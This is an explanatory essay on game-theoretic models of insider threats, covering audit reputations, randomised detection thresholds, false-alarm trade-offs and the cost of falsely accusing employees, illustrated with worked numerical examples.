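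The difference can be large. Suppose the signal is right 95% of the time, and the defender gets 1 for leaving a quiet period alone, 0.3 for ignoring a detected attack and 0 for fighting one. If fighting in a quiet period is worth 0.5, a patient defender gets at least 0.95 on average. If it is worth 0.8, the defender gets only about 0.34 when opponents see very little chance that the defender is committed.

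Most firms presumably find it easier to dismiss someone when they have evidence of theft. But if a firm would rather lose a blameless temp than a thieving engineer who is the only person who understands the servers, its dismissals may not deter potential thieves. The result also requires employees to consider a policy of punishing at random much less likely than one of punishing only detected attacks.

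### Insiders who stay for years

In the 1989 result, each opponent plays only once, whereas an employee may stay for years and may accept a loss today to learn something that will be profitable later.

Suppose an insider believes that the firm either always audits or never does, and can find out which only by attacking, because an audit leaves no trace unless it catches someone. An insider who plays once attacks if the chance that the firm always audits is below 0.4. An insider who plays repeatedly, with a discount factor of 0.8, could exploit a firm that never audits for a discounted total of 4/(1 − 0.8) = 20, and so attacks if that chance is below 0.77. The firm therefore needs a much stronger reputation to deter the repeat player. If audits were visible, this insider would prefer to wait and watch, which carries no risk and is just as informative.

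Similar results hold more generally. *Reputation in perturbed repeated games* proves that a player who may be committed to a fixed action is still guaranteed a minimum payoff against a long-lived opponent, though this minimum is generally lower than the 1989 bound. *Maintaining a Reputation Against a Long-Lived Opponent* (Celentani, Fudenberg and colleagues, 1996) studies an opponent who looks ahead but is less patient than the player with the reputation, as most employees probably are compared with their employers. If both players are equally patient, reputation guarantees much less, except in special kinds of game.

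A long-serving insider can also have a reputation to protect. In the first model by Kreps and Wilson, it makes no difference whether the chain faces many rivals or one who can enter repeatedly. In their second model, the chain is also unsure what the single rival wants, and the two may fight for a long time, each hoping the other will give up first. Staff who routinely pad their expenses might behave like this during a crackdown, carrying on despite the penalties until the firm decides enforcement is hopeless.

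### Why reputations wear off

An administrator who has earned a reputation for random audits will be tempted to skip some. After years of audits at a rate of 0.45, employees are so sure of the rate that one skipped audit hardly changes their beliefs. Skipping it saves the administrator 1 and barely weakens deterrence, and the same is true the next day. But repeated skipping eventually lowers the audit frequency that employees observe, and they realise that the administrator is not committed to the rate.

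Cripps and colleagues model a long-run player who is either committed to a strategy or free to choose, and whose opponents see only noisy evidence of what it does. They prove that if the committed strategy has a single best response but is not part of a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game, opponents of a player who is free to choose eventually become certain that it is not committed, in every Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The theorem also covers perfectly visible actions if the committed strategy is random, because a visible audit is still only noisy evidence of the audit rate.

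A reputation for auditing every time can last forever if audits are visible, because the first missed audit would destroy it. In the audit example, however, this reputation saves the defender nothing.

The theorem is compatible with the 1992 result, which guarantees a patient player almost the full Stackelberg payoff. Cripps and colleagues explain that the two results concern different stretches of time. The 1992 guarantee covers the average discounted payoff from the start of the game, and a sufficiently patient administrator can deter insiders for a very long time before its reputation wears off. The later theorem describes what happens after that. An employee who joins a firm in its thirtieth year of random audits may well arrive after the reputation has worn off.

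The firm's reputation also declines when the firm does not know what its employees believe. *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) extends the result to reputations that their holder cannot observe.

The 2003 paper suggests that reputations last only if new uncertainty keeps arising, for example from some chance that the long-run player's type will change. Replacing the head of security might create such uncertainty. Employees who had concluded that the old head was bluffing would have to work out whether the new one is strict.

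Replacing the employees is less promising if knowledge of the record leaves with them. *Essays on reputation and repeated games* examines a game between a mechanic and a series of customers who know only a sample of past events, in which older events are less likely to appear. If memory fades quickly enough, the mechanic stops caring about reputation and does whatever is most profitable today. The audit example is a different game, but a firm with high staff turnover would similarly gain little from an audit record that new employees never hear about.

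### When the insider has the reputation

Insiders can also use reputation against the defender by behaving well until the defender stops watching. Han and Choi (2020), in *A reputation game on cyber-security and cyber-risk calibration*, model an attacker who can pretend to be a normal user and a defender who may have to announce that it has detected an attack without knowing whether one has taken place. The model therefore concerns the attacker's reputation for being harmless, not the defender's reputation for being strict.

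The audit example shows why pretending can pay. Suppose a quarter of users are malicious. In the one-round Bayesian equilibrium, a malicious user attacks with probability 0.8 and the administrator audits with probability 0.4. If a user does nothing wrong on the first day, and the administrator would have noticed an attack, the chance that this user is malicious falls to

(0.25 × 0.2) / (0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1) = 0.0625.

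This is below the one fifth at which audits become worthwhile, so the administrator stops auditing this user. The malicious user can then attack on the second day for a certain gain of 4, compared with an average gain of zero from attacking on the first day. In a two-day game, malicious users would expect this and wait more often, so the administrator would learn less from a first day without an attack.

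Han and Choi prove that their game has exactly one equilibrium of a standard kind, in which strategies depend only on the current state of play and each action is the best available given the player's current beliefs. They derive explicit formulas for both players' strategies. Having only one such equilibrium is useful in practice because the model then makes a single prediction. Han and Choi use the model to suggest ways of estimating the probability of an attack, which is needed to price cyber-risk.

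## Reputation and the trade-off between detection and false alarms

Most monitoring software gives each person's activity a score and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more innocent people. If attackers ignored the threshold, the administrator could set it using past records, lowering it until the extra attacks caught were no longer worth the extra false alarms.

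Suppose the score is the number of confidential files a person copies in a day, up to four. Half of honest staff copy none, 30% copy one, 15% copy two, 4% copy three and 1% copy four. If past thieves always took four, a threshold of four would have caught all of them while flagging only 1% of honest staff. But an insider who knows the threshold will take three files, and the detection rate drops to zero. Lowering the threshold to three raises the false-alarm rate to 5% and still catches nobody, because the insider then takes two.

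### A threshold that insiders cannot predict

Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, modelled this problem as a game between a malicious user and an administrator. A share *π* of users are malicious, and the rest behave according to a distribution that both players know. A malicious user gains the value of whatever they take and loses *c* if the system flags them. They keep what they took even when caught, as when someone reads the alert only after the files have gone. The administrator loses what the malicious user takes, gains *c* for each one caught, and loses *f* for each false alarm.

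In the file example, each file is worth 1, so an insider will mix between taking two files and taking three only if the third file raises the chance of an alarm by exactly 1/*c*. The same holds for every other step in the range the insider uses. The administrator produces these equal increases by choosing the threshold at random, with probability 1/*c* for each threshold in the range.

The insider's probabilities come from the administrator's payoffs. Thresholds of *h* and *h* + 1 treat everyone alike except people who copy exactly *h* files. The lower threshold gains *c* for each malicious user in that group and costs *f* for each honest one. If *P*(*h*) is the share of honest users who copy *h* files and *α*(*h*) is the share of malicious users who do, the administrator is indifferent when

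*πα*(*h*)*c* = (1 − *π*)*P*(*h*)*f*,

which gives

*α*(*h*) = [(1 − *π*)/*π*] × (*f*/*c*) × *P*(*h*).

So the insider imitates honest staff, using a scaled-up copy of their distribution, but only over the more profitable actions. If a quarter of users are malicious and *c* and *f* are both 5, the scaling factor is 3:

| Files copied | Honest users | Malicious users | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
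| 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 30% | 40% | 0% |
| 2 | 15% | 45% | 20% |
| 3 | 4% | 12% | 40% |
| 4 | 1% | 3% | 60% |

The administrator uses thresholds of two, three and four with probability 0.2 each, and raises no alarms at all with probability 0.4. A malicious user then expects a payoff of 1 from taking any number of files between one and four. (The formula doesn't apply to one file, because the administrator never sets the threshold that low. The 40% is what remains after the other rows.)

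This policy detects 15.6% of malicious users, with a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. A fixed threshold of three has almost the same false-alarm rate but detects none of them. The administrator loses an average of 0.45 per user when randomising, compared with 0.69 under the best fixed threshold.

The defender lets someone who copies four files escape 40% of the time because a large haul is no stronger evidence of guilt than a small one. Few malicious users take four files, and Bayes' rule gives a 50% chance that someone who did is malicious, the same as for someone who copied two or three. The chances are equal because the insider imitates honest behaviour.

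If a false alarm costs 10 instead of 5, the administrator stops using the threshold of two. False alarms fall to 1.2%, detection falls to 7.2%, and the insider's payoff doubles from 1 to 2. The payoff changes in jumps, as Dritsoula and colleagues also found in their simulations. In this example, the payoff is 1 for any false-alarm cost between about 3.3 and 8.3, so an insider needs only a rough idea of how much the firm dislikes false alarms.

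### Which behaviour to flag

Real systems monitor many features, such as working hours, destinations and volumes. With ten possible patterns of behaviour, there are 1,024 ways to divide them into suspicious and innocent. Dritsoula and colleagues proved that the administrator can rank the patterns by their value to the attacker and consider only the 11 thresholds on that ranking without doing any worse. In equilibrium, the probability of an alarm never falls as a pattern's value to the attacker rises, and the administrator can produce any set of probabilities with this property by choosing among the thresholds at random.

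In the model, a login at 3 a.m. deserves attention only if working at that hour makes a theft more valuable, because an insider who gained nothing from the odd hour would log in at the usual time. Anomaly detection, by contrast, usually flags whatever is unusual. Behaviour that no honest user ever shows deserves attention even if it doesn't make a theft more valuable, because flagging it causes no false alarms.

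The 2016 paper also tests whether an extra source of data is worth having. The attacker can access a valuable server up to twice while scanning the network for other targets. Aggressive scanning is more rewarding but produces many failed connections, which are less common among honest users. The administrator's payoff rises when it starts using data on failed connections without the attacker's knowledge. Most of this gain disappears once the attacker learns of the change and adapts, but the administrator is still better off than without the data.

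A firm that wants to catch insiders therefore has a reason to keep new sensors secret, while one that wants to deter them has to let them know it can detect them. The classification game models only catching insiders. *A Game-Theoretical Approach for Finding Optimal Strategies in an Intruder Classification Game* studies an earlier version, in which a spy hides among spammers, and proves that the defender's equilibrium strategy is the one that does best against an attacker who responds as well as possible. That is also the best strategy the defender could announce in advance, so the defender gains nothing by committing to a strategy first.

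This is because catching an attacker gives the defender exactly what the attacker loses, so the defender has no reason to prefer deterrence to detection. In the audit example, by contrast, the administrator gains nothing from punishing the insider, and commitment cuts the administrator's loss from 1 to about 0.4 per round. Most firms are probably closer to the audit example, since dismissing a thief rarely brings in any money.

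Dritsoula and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions don't suit every problem. A spam filter, for instance, blocks a message before the sender gains anything from it. The assumptions better fit workplace fraud that the firm discovers weeks later.

### Smart insiders and naive attackers

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2008), in *Towards Effective Defense Against Insider Attacks*, treat the defender's reputation as central to the problem. A longer follow-up article, *Maintaining defender's reputation in anomaly detection against insider attacks* (2010), distinguishes smart insiders, who learn from past attacks and adapt to avoid detection and punishment, from naive attackers, who know nothing of this history and attack regardless.

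The 2010 article proposes two algorithms for establishing a reputation, one for systems where all attackers are smart insiders and the other for systems that also have naive attackers. According to its theoretical analysis and performance tests, the algorithms significantly improve the trade-off between detection and false alarms.

A simple illustration, which is not one of those algorithms, shows how a reputation can improve the trade-off without any change to the detector. A firm has 1,000 staff, of whom 995 are honest and five are smart insiders. Each insider can attack once per period, with the payoffs from the audit example, so they stop if they expect a detection rate above 40%. The firm's detector has two settings:

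- The strict threshold requires strong evidence. It detects 30% of attacks and flags 1% of honest staff.
- The loose threshold detects 70% of attacks and flags 8% of honest staff.

If the firm chooses its setting at random, using the loose one a share *x* of the time, the detection rate is 0.3 + 0.4*x*. This exceeds 40% when *x* is more than a quarter.

| Policy | False alarms per period | Attacks per period | Undetected attacks per period |
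|---|---|---|---|
| Always strict | 10 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Always loose | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Loose just over a quarter of the time | 27 | 0 | 0 |

Mixing the settings deters insiders as effectively as always using the loose setting, with about a third of the false alarms. Compared with the strict setting, it adds about 17 false alarms and prevents 3.5 undetected attacks. That is worthwhile if an undetected attack harms the firm more than about five false alarms do.

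The policy fails if insiders can tell which setting is in force, because they will wait for a strict day. It may also be unnecessary if the detector has settings in between. A single threshold that detected 40% of attacks might flag only 2% of honest staff, producing 20 false alarms instead of 27. The case for mixing is stronger when insiders, like the file thief, can keep their activity just below any threshold they know.

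### Building the record

Smart insiders respond to the detection rate they expect, which may differ from the true one. Suppose they estimate the rate from the firm's record, in which it caught six of 20 attackers under the strict setting. If the firm starts using the loose setting 26% of the time, the true detection rate becomes 40.4%, but the average in the record would pass 40% only after about 500 more attacks.

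If the firm always uses the loose setting, the record passes 40% after about seven attacks, which takes less than two periods. Over two periods, this produces about 104 more false alarms than mixing would. The firm can then return to mixing. A defender that starts with a poor reputation should therefore be much stricter with its staff at first than it plans to be later, provided that staff hear about the attackers it catches.

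### When some attackers ignore the record

Now suppose only three of the five attackers are smart and the other two are naive. Reputation has no effect on the naive attackers, so the firm has to catch them.

| Policy | False alarms per period | Attacks per period | Undetected attacks per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always strict | 10 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Loose just over a quarter of the time | 27 | 2 | 1.2 |
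| Always loose | 80 | 2 | 0.6 |

Raising use of the loose setting to a quarter of the time makes the smart insiders stop. Raising it further only helps to catch the other two. Going from a quarter of the time to constant use adds 52 false alarms and catches 0.6 more attacks, or about 87 false alarms for each additional attack caught.

The best policy depends on how the firm weighs an undetected attack against a false alarm. If an undetected attack is less than eight times as bad as a false alarm, the firm should stay with the strict setting. If it is more than 87 times as bad, the firm should always use the loose setting. Between those values, the firm should mix the two settings.

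An administrator who treats the attack rate as fixed would never mix the strict and loose settings. Expecting five attacks whatever it did, this administrator would use the strict setting if an undetected attack did less harm than 35 false alarms, and the loose setting otherwise. If an undetected attack actually does as much harm as 20 false alarms, the firm suffers attacks it could easily have deterred. If it does as much harm as 50, the firm investigates 52 more innocent people per period than it should.

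Naive attackers also make the firm's record harder to interpret. If attacks continue, the administrator may wrongly conclude that the firm's reputation has failed and use the loose setting more, even though the remaining attackers would not respond to any reputation. Dritsoula and colleagues suggest that a defender could first look for attackers who follow a consistent pattern, such as an automated script, and use the randomised strategy against the rest. A narrow rule that caught the two naive attackers with few false alarms would burden the firm much less than the loose setting.

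### When every alarm is false

If all five attackers are smart and the firm deters them, it still gets 27 alarms per period, all of them false. A manager who sees only the alarms could reasonably conclude that the detector is useless. Going back to the strict setting would cut about 17 investigations per period, and at first nothing bad would happen, because insiders would not learn that detection had weakened until one of them risked an attack.

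If some attackers are naive, insiders would notice a drop in detection sooner, because the firm would catch fewer of those naive attackers. A firm without naive attackers could stage test attacks and tell staff how many it caught. The results would also give the manager a better measure of the detector than the share of alarms that turn out to be real.

*A Game Theoretical Framework on Intrusion Detection in Heterogeneous Networks* (Chen and Leneutre, 2009) describes a game in which an attacker chooses which parts of a network to attack and a defender chooses which to monitor. Chen and Leneutre note that constant monitoring wastes resources when attacks are infrequent. The defender's incentive to monitor less determines the attack rate in this game.

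For a single target worth 1, the attacker gains 1 and the defender loses 1 if an attack goes undetected, and the payoffs are reversed if the defender detects it. Monitoring costs *m*, detects a share *d* of attacks and raises a false alarm in a share *a* of innocent periods, at a cost of *f* each. If the attacker attacks with probability *q*, monitoring improves the defender's payoff by 2*dq* and costs *m* + (1 − *q*)*af*. The defender is willing to mix when these are equal, which gives

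*q* = (*m* + *af*) / (2*d* + *af*).

False alarms make monitoring less attractive to the defender, so attacks must be more frequent before the defender will monitor. The table uses the two settings from the staff example, with a monitoring cost of 0.05 and an attack that costs the attacker 0.5.

| Cost of a false alarm | Attack probability, strict | Attack probability, loose |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.1% | 6.3% |
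| 2 | 11.3% | 13.5% |

When false alarms do the defender little harm, the loose setting leads to fewer attacks. When they do more harm, the defender monitors less often, so the loose setting leads to more attacks, even though it is more than twice as likely to detect each one. A firm that could commit to monitoring would avoid this problem.

### The cost of accusing innocent people

So far we have treated a false alarm as a cost to the firm, but it may also harm the person it flags. If each period is a month and alarms fall on honest staff independently, the strict setting flags 11% of them at least once a year. Mixing the two settings flags 28%, and always using the loose one flags 63%. In practice, alarms would probably fall repeatedly on people with unusual jobs, so fewer people would be flagged, but some of them would be investigated again and again.

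Punishing innocent people weakens deterrence even if nobody resents it, because an insider who abstains also risks punishment, so attacking adds less risk. If an innocent employee loses 6 from a false alarm, as a caught attacker does, the expected payoff from abstaining is −6*a* instead of 0. The detection rate needed for deterrence then rises from 0.4 to 0.4 + 0.6*a*. The firm must use the loose setting about 30% of the time instead of 25%, which raises the number of false alarms from 27 to 31.

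Resentment could do more damage, but the evidence is indirect. The Davis Lu case and the sabotage cases that Cappelli and colleagues studied show that a grievance can come before an attack. They do not show how often a false accusation leads to one, because case files leave out people who felt wronged and did nothing. The 2026 model in which repeated restrictions push users towards attacking includes this effect as an assumption.

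False accusations may also reduce detection, because staff who have seen the firm treat an innocent colleague badly may keep their suspicions of others to themselves. This loss could exceed the gain in detection from a lower threshold.

Even a small amount of resentment over false accusations can eventually cancel the benefit of reputation. Suppose that one in a hundred falsely accused employees becomes an attacker whom reputation cannot deter, and that nobody leaves the firm. In the firm with three smart insiders and two naive attackers, mixing creates about 0.27 new attackers per period, compared with 0.10 under the strict setting. After about 24 periods, mixing leads to more undetected attacks than the strict setting does.

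The one-in-a-hundred figure is invented, and the calculation treats every alarm as an accusation. If the firm checks alarms discreetly and confronts only one flagged employee in ten, the benefit lasts about 240 periods. Investigating alarms carefully before accusing anyone may therefore matter as much as the threshold.
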